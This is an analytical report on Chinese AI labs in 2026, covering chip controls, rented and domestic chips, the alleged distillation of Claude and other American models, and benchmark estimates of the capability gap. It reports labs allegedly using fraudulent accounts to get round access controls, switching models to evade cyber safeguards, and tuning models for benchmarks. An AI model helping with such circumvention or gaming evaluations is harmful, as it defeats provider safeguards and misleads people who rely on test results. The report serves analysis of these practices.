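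Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, published in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes a "Footnote 4" designation that would extend the ban to more foreign-made products. However, the entries in the official notice have no such footnote.

Zhipu said at the time that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it had its own model technology from end to end. It did have its own model technology, and its revenue more than doubled that year. But it relied on other companies for chips, and a year later it did not have enough of them.

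### Getting more from each chip

The most important way to save computing power is the mixture-of-experts design. Developers divide large parts of the network into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them to process each token. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion, or about 3%, for each token. A conventional model of the same size would need about 31 times as much calculation. The actual saving is smaller because a conventional model could match K2 with fewer than a trillion parameters.

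Z.ai used the design to more than double the size of its model. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, up from 355 billion in the previous generation, but the number used for each token rose only from 32 billion to 40 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026). The training text also grew, from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, GLM-5 took only about 55% more computing power to train than its predecessor.

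Mixture-of-experts models still need a lot of memory, because the router may select any expert at any moment. This is one reason to use lower-precision numbers. At 16 bits per parameter, K2 takes up 2,000 gigabytes, while a server with eight H200s has about 1,130. At 4 bits, it takes up 500 and fits. Chips also move lower-precision numbers faster, and many calculate faster with them.

Using fewer bits per number introduces rounding errors, which can make a model worse. Moonshot imitated 4-bit rounding during K2 Thinking's post-training so that the model learned to work with it. DeepSeek had already done much of V3's training in 8-bit numbers. Distillation can also save computing power, because training on a stronger model's answers replaces some of the trial and error.

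### Rented chips

A start-up that can't buy enough chips can rent them, and Moonshot's rentals have caused the most controversy. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba Cloud had given Moonshot access to 20,000 H200s, which Alibaba denies. That many H200s, working as one cluster, could in principle repeat K2's main training run in under five days.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises financing documents that describe a much smaller deal, which Bloomberg reported in November 2026. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that requires a licence for export to China. The servers were in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, and belonged to a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. That company had bought them from a business that mainly sells alcoholic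 drinks. The rent was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg put at about four and a half times the American rate.

Moonshot says the documents are inaccurate and that it has no business relationship with the owner. The records stopped mentioning Moonshot after Bloomberg asked for comment, which could mean that someone corrected a mistake or hid a deal. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had an export licence.

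The White House has separately accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned Nvidia chips. K3 came out in July, before the alleged deal for the Qingyang servers, so those servers can't be the evidence for that accusation. At the usual eight chips per server, they would also have held only 256 chips, which is useful for experiments or serving customers but very few for training a model of K3's size. The servers may still be part of wider smuggling, which SemiAnalysis estimates has brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China.

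Chinese chips are also available for rent. In August 2026 Alibaba Cloud began renting out linked groups of its own Zhenwu M890 chips from Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud Makes Its M890 AI Supernode Available in China* (2026). The US government can't withdraw this capacity because no American licence covers it, but Alibaba doesn't have enough. Sean (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud*, reports that the company's AI cloud business grew 53% in one quarter, and that its chief executive has warned that growth may slow to 30–45% until more of its own chips ship.

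### Chinese chips

Z.ai has gone furthest among the tigers in serving models on Chinese chips. It adapted GLM-5 to processors from Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. In its results for the first half of 2026, filed with the Hong Kong exchange on HKEXnews, Z.ai reported a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips for serving and an 80% fall in the cost of serving a token since the start of the year. The cost figure is the company's own and probably reflects better software and busier servers as well as cheaper chips. In November Z.ai and Moore Threads launched a serving system built from Chinese parts, which they call a "token factory", according to Yicai's *AI进化速递丨智谱、摩尔线程等联合发布国产AI Token工厂解决方案* (2026).

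Z.ai has considered designing its own chip because of rising demand and the American controls, three people with knowledge of the plan told Liu and Osawa for *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip*. Chip design takes years, and the company would still need a factory to make the chip.

Training on Chinese chips is harder, and the boldest claim comes from Meituan, a delivery company outside the six. It says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese processors. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that the model performs on par with OpenAI and Anthropic models from February 2026. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA–Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that this would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began. If Meituan's account is accurate, Chinese chips can now handle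 a very large training run. The run may still have been slow or expensive, and Meituan's large revenues mean it can afford more waste than a start-up.

The low price of Chinese chips helps. George Chen, of the consultancy Asia Group, told Gordon that the money for one Nvidia chip buys ten from Huawei or another local maker. The better comparison is the cost of a finished training run or of a million tokens, which also depends on how many local chips match one Nvidia chip, how much electricity they use and how long engineers spend adapting the software.

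Chinese AI chips are improving. In September, Alibaba announced the Zhenwu V900, which reportedly has three times the computing performance of its predecessor (TechNode, *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip*, 2026). Alibaba calls it the most powerful AI chip in China (ABC News, *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans*, 2026).

### Z.ai's shortage in February 2026

GLM-4.7 attracted so many programmers that Z.ai cut daily new subscriptions to its coding service to 20% of their previous level from 23 January, according to Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars*. The company launched GLM-5 on 12 February and raised subscription prices by 30% to 60% the same day. API prices rose by 67% to 100%.

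Demand still exceeded capacity within hours. Users waited in queues and got slow, halting answers. Z.ai added Chinese chips several times without catching up, and on 16 February it publicly asked chipmakers and companies with spare computing power for help, CnTechPost reports. It offered chipmakers access to its core technical interfaces so they could help make GLM-5 run faster.

Many of the complaints were about how Z.ai rationed its computing power. Subscribers to Max, the top plan, got GLM-5 in full. Those on Pro, the middle plan, could face limits at busy times, and those on Lite, the cheapest, would get it only after the Lunar New Year, gradually and at off-peak hours. Z.ai apologised for unclear rules, an overly slow rollout and a badly designed upgrade scheme, and offered refunds to Lite and Pro users. Zhong reports in *Zhipu apologises for three GLM-5 missteps* that Z.ai's shares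 fell 22.76% in a day while the Hong Kong market rose. The shares had climbed steeply earlier in the month, so the fall may have been partly a correction.

Z.ai is the clearest case of scarce chips limiting a tiger's growth. It turned away many customers who were willing to pay higher prices. Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that Z.ai was still issuing refunds in April, and that Moonshot and MiniMax were also struggling with overloaded or suspended services. The shortage slowed Z.ai's growth but did not stop it. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was about 954 million yuan, five times the figure for a year earlier.

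Besides the export controls, the causes included demand from agents, which use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens as ordinary chat, and a worldwide shortage of chip manufacturing capacity. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for its subscribers in 2025, even though the controls do not restrict which chips it can buy. Z.ai faced the same surge in demand and had fewer places to buy chips.

### Do the controls hold Chinese labs back?

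One interpretation is that the controls work. Companies would hardly pay three times last year's price for an H200 if Chinese chips and clever software were an adequate substitute. The effect is easiest to see in serving models, where Z.ai had to refuse customers. The controls probably also reduce the number of experiments a lab can run before it commits to a new model, though outsiders can't measure that reduction.

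Another view is that scarcity has made Chinese labs better at engineering. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Gordon that shortages of chips, money and talent make many labs careful with their resources. Gordon suggests that the controls may even have helped to lower prices, because labs had to get more out of weaker hardware. The release of K3, so close to the American frontier, seems to support this view.

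Chip scarcity probably sped up the work on efficiency, but it is a weak explanation for the methods themselves. Google researchers were building mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, five years before the controls, and OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025 use the same design. American labs can also apply the methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, using many more chips. A Chinese lab that uses 10,000 chips efficiently could still do more with 50,000.

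Some of the scarcity is also Beijing's choice. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be enough for 30 clusters of the size Bloomberg says Moonshot used. Beijing is accepting a shortage now to build up China's chip industry, which would make sense if it expects Washington to tighten the rules again.

K3 is the hardest evidence to interpret because its significance depends heavily on how Moonshot trained it. If Moonshot used few or weak chips, the controls did not stop a Chinese start-up from coming close to the frontier. If the White House is right that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips, K3 provides little evidence of how well a lab can do without them and much stronger evidence that the US enforces its rules poorly.

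## Training on American models: the distillation dispute

In September 2026 US agencies accused Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai (Zhipu) and StepFun, the four AI tigers that still train general models, of training those models on the answers of American models without permission. The Chinese government rejects the accusation. Such training, called distillation, has probably improved the tigers' post-training a good deal, but it can't account for their base models. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much it added.

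### How distillation works

A developer sends a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, to a stronger model, the teacher. The developer collects the answers, throws out the wrong or badly written ones and trains a weaker model, the student, on the rest. The student receives a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the student's parameters to make the token in the teacher's answer more likely, and repeats this for each token in every answer.

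In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to match the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible next token, which carry far more information than the single token the teacher picks. Companies that sell access to a model mostly return only text, so an outsider usually has to train the student on finished answers and needs more examples.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), includes a small academic example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and translating them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. That model was already capable, and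 the researchers needed only a few thousand good answers.

The most valuable thing to copy is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls this reasoning the most expensive capability to build and the one where American labs lead most clearly. A model trained on the chain of thought can learn how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. For this reason, American companies often show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

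A teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning, write practice tasks or clean training data. The student doesn't imitate the teacher's answers in these cases, but the developer still saves the work of building graders and tasks.

The student learns only behaviour that shows up in the teacher's output and doesn't get the teacher's parameters, design or training data. According to AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The student also needs a good base model, because a model that can't do the mathematics learns little from a worked proof. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

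### What the rules allow

Distillation is not illegal, and AI companies routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Developers can also learn from open-weight models if the licence permits it. But OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A Chinese lab that trains on Claude's answers is therefore likely to break Anthropic's rules on both training and access.

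Breaching terms of service is normally a contract matter. Anthropic also alleges payment with stolen cards, which would be fraud whatever the purpose.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote in July 2026 that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that large, covert campaigns to take American technology were unacceptable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) points out that this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open-weight models, which many American businesses use.

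Critics reply that American labs trained on other people's work without asking, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The US agencies answer that the Chinese companies got around access controls, whereas American labs scraped the open web. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* accepts that distinction but describes it as narrower than the agencies suggest. The critics' comparison has some merit, because pirated books were not on the open web in any ordinary sense, but it doesn't make the Chinese companies' alleged conduct permissible.

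### The accusations

According to Just Security, an American online law journal, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer.

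DeepSeek was the best known of the three, but it accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths, mostly about programming and using software tools. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic identified Moonshot partly by matching data attached to the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

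The US government took up the complaint in April, when Kratsios issued a memorandum on distillation by Chinese entities. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a State Department cable then named the same three companies. In July, within a week of Kimi K3's launch, Kratsios alleged more specifically that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation to copy Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

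On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence of state direction.

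Anthropic published new figures two days later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which accuses seven Chinese labs. The table lists Anthropic's counts next to the American models that the agencies named, according to SecureWorld's summary.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | American models in the agencies' advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
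| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May–July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | Claude and Gemini models |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days, June–July 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| StepFun | not named | not named | Claude and GPT-5 models |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days, July 2026 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
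| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May–July 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 |

The periods differ, so the totals are not directly comparable. DeepSeek's came to about 860,000 exchanges a day, against about 250,000 for Moonshot.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot sometimes answered its own customers with Claude. Over ten days, according to Anthropic, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send Claude almost 300,000 requests meant for Kimi, and showed customers Claude's replies as if they were Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of these exchanges and used them for training. It makes the same complaint about DeepSeek. If the allegation about Moonshot is true, some people who judged Kimi by using Moonshot's own service were partly judging Claude. Tests on downloaded weights would not have this problem.

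Anthropic alleges that Z.ai collected Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up, score training data and write practice tasks with solutions. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect customers' exchanges for training, but that inference is weaker evidence than a count of MiniMax's own requests.

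These claims warrant caution because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, has long supported export controls on chips, and bases its attributions on internal records that outsiders can't inspect. The agencies' advisory provides some confirmation, but it isn't fully independent because it draws on industry disclosures and repeats the 24-hour detail about MiniMax.

The two September documents also emphasize different Anthropic models. The agencies name Fable 5 as a source of K3's training data. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributes to Chinese labs targeted its Opus models, and that only one distillation case in its report involved a Fable or Mythos model. Moonshot may have used both Opus and Fable, but the public evidence is much stronger for Opus.

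### The Chinese response

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six answered requests for comment in September. This leaves the Chinese government and state media to argue China's side.

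The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily answered the April accusations in *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry responded to the K3 accusation on 27 July and to the agencies' advisory on 9 September. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI.

Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against real theft, a US official told Reuters. The Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

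After Anthropic's September report, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation is not into distillation as such. Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Alibaba's much larger campaign is not the focus.

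Two cases in Anthropic's account help explain the regulator's concern. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about one person, including video from cameras outside military sites. Another user, an engineer, exposed working passwords and internal code from several large Chinese companies. If the account is right, both unknowingly sent this material to an American company. The investigation suggests Beijing takes at least part of the account seriously, though it publicly rejects the US accusations.

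### How much of the catch-up it explains

The US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to the US official who described the Chengdu talks. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

How much the exchanges with Claude could have contributed to Moonshot's models depends on the stage of training. Moonshot could not have built a base model from its 23 million exchanges alone. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, they would total about 115 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2's base model. Even at 50,000 tokens each, which is possible for long programming tasks, they would come to about 7%. Moonshot also launched K3 on 16 July, so it must have done most of the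 work on K3's base model before the end of the period Anthropic's count covers.

For post-training, however, 23 million exchanges is a very large set, over 2,000 times the size of the Shanghai researchers' set. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and agent tasks from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. The tigers make several models from each base by repeating the post-training, so gains at this stage affect how quickly they can release new models.

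GLM-5.3 is the best example. It was much better than GLM-5.2 at cybersecurity, and Z.ai attributed all of the new model's gains to post-training. Anthropic alleges that before the release, Z.ai's researchers built hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws, collected solutions from another American lab's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade them. The timing and subject of this alleged work are consistent with the cybersecurity gain. But Z.ai's own agents also built and checked practice tasks, so answers from American models may not have produced most of the improvement.

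K3's abilities are less clear evidence of distillation. Testers found K3 much weaker at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, than its strong general scores would suggest. Distillation could explain this gap, because a student model learns little about subjects its teacher refuses to discuss, and Anthropic put extra cyber safeguards on Fable. But Moonshot may not have trained K3 to write exploits, which requires specialised tasks and graders. Anthropic also says that a distilled model can gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the exchanges it learns from barely touch on the subject. If so, K3's weakness is poor evidence that it learned from Claude.

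GLM-5.1 is evidence to the contrary, since it outscored the American model it had allegedly learned from on a test with unpublished questions, whose answers Z.ai could not have copied. But a student model can outscore its teacher without gaining any ability the teacher lacks. If the teacher solves a problem 60% of the time, four independent attempts have about a 97% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A developer who keeps only correct attempts trains the student on better work than the teacher usually produces. The specific allegations about Z.ai also concern the middle of 2026, after GLM-5.1 came out in the spring, so they provide little evidence of how Z.ai trained that model.

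The release dates of two American models weaken part of the case against DeepSeek. SecureWorld's summary of the advisory links the training of V3 and R1 to a campaign against several American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Those two models came out in August 2025, more than six months after R1, so they could have helped DeepSeek's later versions but not the original V3 and R1, which shocked investors. The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data, assuming DeepSeek did use distilled data.

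Architecture is the strongest evidence of the Chinese companies' own contribution. Moonshot could not have got K3's new attention design or its better scaling efficiency by copying Claude's answers. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers who objected to Kratsios's accusation in July made this point about K3 and also complained that the government had shown no proof. That complaint is weaker now that Anthropic has published its counts. However, Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude for research on model architecture, so American models may sometimes have helped with the engineering too.

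ByteDance, which is far larger than Moonshot, banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023. Yet The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* suggests that ByteDance's models look worse on benchmarks than its enormous number of users would imply. One would expect this if distillation helped a lot, but ByteDance's focus on a mass-market chatbot could also explain it, and one company can't settle the question.

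The decisive experiment would be to repeat K3's post-training without any answers from American models and compare the result with the original, which only Moonshot could do. On the public evidence, distillation looks like an important shortcut in programming, reasoning and tool use. That evidence doesn't support calling it the main reason for Chinese models' performance, because that claim leaves out the contribution of the base models.

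A lab that relies on distillation also has less to copy as it catches up. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's argument in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as American companies get better at detecting the practice. If he is right, the capability gap should widen again as American defences improve. If the gap stays the same, that would suggest the Chinese labs depended on distillation less than Washington believes.

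### What happens to safety training

In February Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the original. By September it said more firmly that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". Anthropic has an obvious interest in the claim, but the basic mechanism is simple.

Another company can't copy the filters and monitoring on Anthropic's servers by collecting Claude's answers. A model trained on those answers could in principle learn Claude's trained refusals, because they are part of its behaviour. But a lab collecting millions of answers about programming will see few refusals and will probably discard most of them as useless. Its model then learns Claude's programming skill with almost no examples of when Claude declines.

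A distilled model's safeguards depend on the safety training its developer adds. It is therefore a little misleading to say that distillation strips safeguards out, since the student model never had them. A developer can also use distillation to teach a model restraint. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from them. The same method would work for questions about weapons if a company collected Claude's refusals.

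Anthropic's more worrying claim is that a student model trained mostly on ordinary programming and analysis can become more useful for biological or cyber attacks, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. If so, a lab that avoided dangerous prompts would still need its own safeguards. Anthropic cites its own research for this, and K3's weakness at writing exploits suggests that the effect is at least uneven.

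A model's safeguards can still limit what others learn from its outputs. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to collect cyber material from Fable but gave up because the safeguards made the results too poor. Its researchers then turned to Opus 4.6 and the other American lab's model, which they judged to be less protected. Z.ai could still get much of what it wanted from those models.

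## How far behind the US frontier the models are

On broad tests of ability, the best Chinese models of mid-2026 were about as good as US models released four to eight months earlier. The gap is only a few weeks in some popular rankings, and the companies' own launch announcements often suggest there is hardly any gap. These estimates differ mainly because they are based on different tests.

### Turning test scores into months

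To measure the capability gap, an evaluator has to score models from both countries on one scale and find when a US model first reached a given Chinese model's score.

The first step is harder, because every test covers only a few skills. CAISI, the US government's testing body, combines many tests using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and chooses the values that best predict which models solved which tasks. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the formula for the chance that a model solves a task:

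p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance.

On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task about 91% of the time.

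On an easy task that the weaker model solves 90% of the time, its odds of success are 9 to 1. The rival's odds are ten times higher, at 90 to 1, so it succeeds about 99% of the time. The same difference in ability that raised the success rate by 41 percentage points on the first task raises it by only 9 here. Two models can therefore have nearly equal scores on an easy test and still differ a lot in ability.

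For the second step, CAISI plots each country's record-setting models by release date and fits a straight line through them, starting with OpenAI's o1 from 2024. The gap is the horizontal distance between a Chinese model and the US line. CAISI also names the US model with the closest score, which is easier for outsiders to check.

This method measures how long ago US models reached the performance of today's Chinese models. It doesn't measure how long Chinese companies will need to match today's best US model. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calls these the backward-looking gap and the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The blogger also notes that a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two US models. Counting from the weaker US model gives a longer gap.

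### CAISI's results

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 but did not estimate how many months it was behind the US frontier. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In mathematics it was close to GPT-5, which was released three months earlier. It scored 93.1% against GPT-5's 91.8% on one set of competition problems, and 84.3% against 91.9% on another.

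K2 Thinking was weaker at practical programming. It scored 56.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in published software. GPT-5 scored 63.0%, and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, more than five months before K2 Thinking, scored 66.7%.

CAISI's next result, from May 2026, was for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested so far. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, level with GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 800 on the ability scale, compared with 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

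Z.ai (Zhipu) did better with GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

The gap seems to have shrunk from eight months to six in less than two months, though some of the apparent narrowing may come from changes to CAISI's tests. In between, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%, and added a new hacking test.

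### Why company scores look better

Z.ai said GLM-5.2's programming ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, its own unpublished programming test. Similarly, DeepSeek's figures implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind the US frontier, while CAISI's implied eight.

The companies' numbers are mostly accurate. CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's tests, one in science and one in mathematics, and got the same results. Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Artificial Analysis measured 67.2%, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Estimates of the gap differ mainly because companies choose which test results to publish.

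CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 depend heavily on that choice. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language, and CAISI counts how many hidden checks the new version passes. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that only selected partners could use.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
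| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 is 14 points behind Mythos Preview on the public test and 38 behind on the unpublished one. The gap may be smaller on the public test because developers can prepare for it. SWE-Bench Verified takes its problems from 12 popular software projects, so the correct repairs are online and can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also train a model on similar problems without copying any answers.

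Another possible reason for the difference is that SWE-Bench Verified has become too easy to separate the best models, but this explains only part of it. Comparing odds allows for the easier test, and Mythos Preview's lead is still twice as large on PortBench (about 5.6-fold) as on SWE-Bench Verified (about 2.8-fold).

PortBench also tests a different kind of work, and Chinese models may be worse at it. GPT-5.5 scored only three points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, but Opus 4.8 scored 26 points lower, so a big drop doesn't prove that a company trained its model for the public test. The table is good evidence that SWE-Bench Verified understates the gap in programming, but weaker evidence of why it does.

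Mathematics tests are now almost useless for this comparison. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on problems from a Stanford tournament, and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. When a company publishes several results like these, they are accurate, but readers learn little from them about which model is better.

### The reception of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few days many people thought China had caught up. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described awe among developers and alarm in Washington. The next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.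 Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance.

K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites on Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 on its composite index, just behind Fable 5 at 60 and Sol at 59.

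Moonshot published its own results for K3 on 35 tests. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the tests measured either vision or work as an agent. scaling01 points out that Moonshot included no test of very long documents and no serious mathematics test.

Two newsletter writers urged caution. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, suspected "benchmaxxing" in *Import AI 465*, meaning tuning a model for benchmarks in a way that harms its other abilities. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind, and at least four. thezvi added that K3 ran every benchmark at maximum effort, typically using far more tokens than Fable or Sol did in similar tests.

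scaling01 made the most careful estimate of K3's gap, using two scales. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, which puts the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months.

The second scale was the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group. It uses item response theory, as CAISI does, but also estimates how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones. On this scale K3 came between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which makes the gap 4.4 to 5.3 months. The blogger calculated K3's score from early results, so it could still change. The score was lower partly because K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

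Artificial Analysis chooses how much each test counts in its index, and scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the total. Chinese companies work hardest on these skills because programmers are their main customers. The index may therefore be a good guide for a programmer choosing a model, but the estimate of four to five months is more convincing for overall ability.

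GLM-5.2's gap also depends on the measure used. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matches GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI's comparison with GPT-5.2 gives a gap of six months. CAISI has no figure for K3's overall ability, because the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

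A six-month gap is also a larger difference in capability when models are improving faster. According to scaling01, the length of programming task that a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader can.

### The newest models

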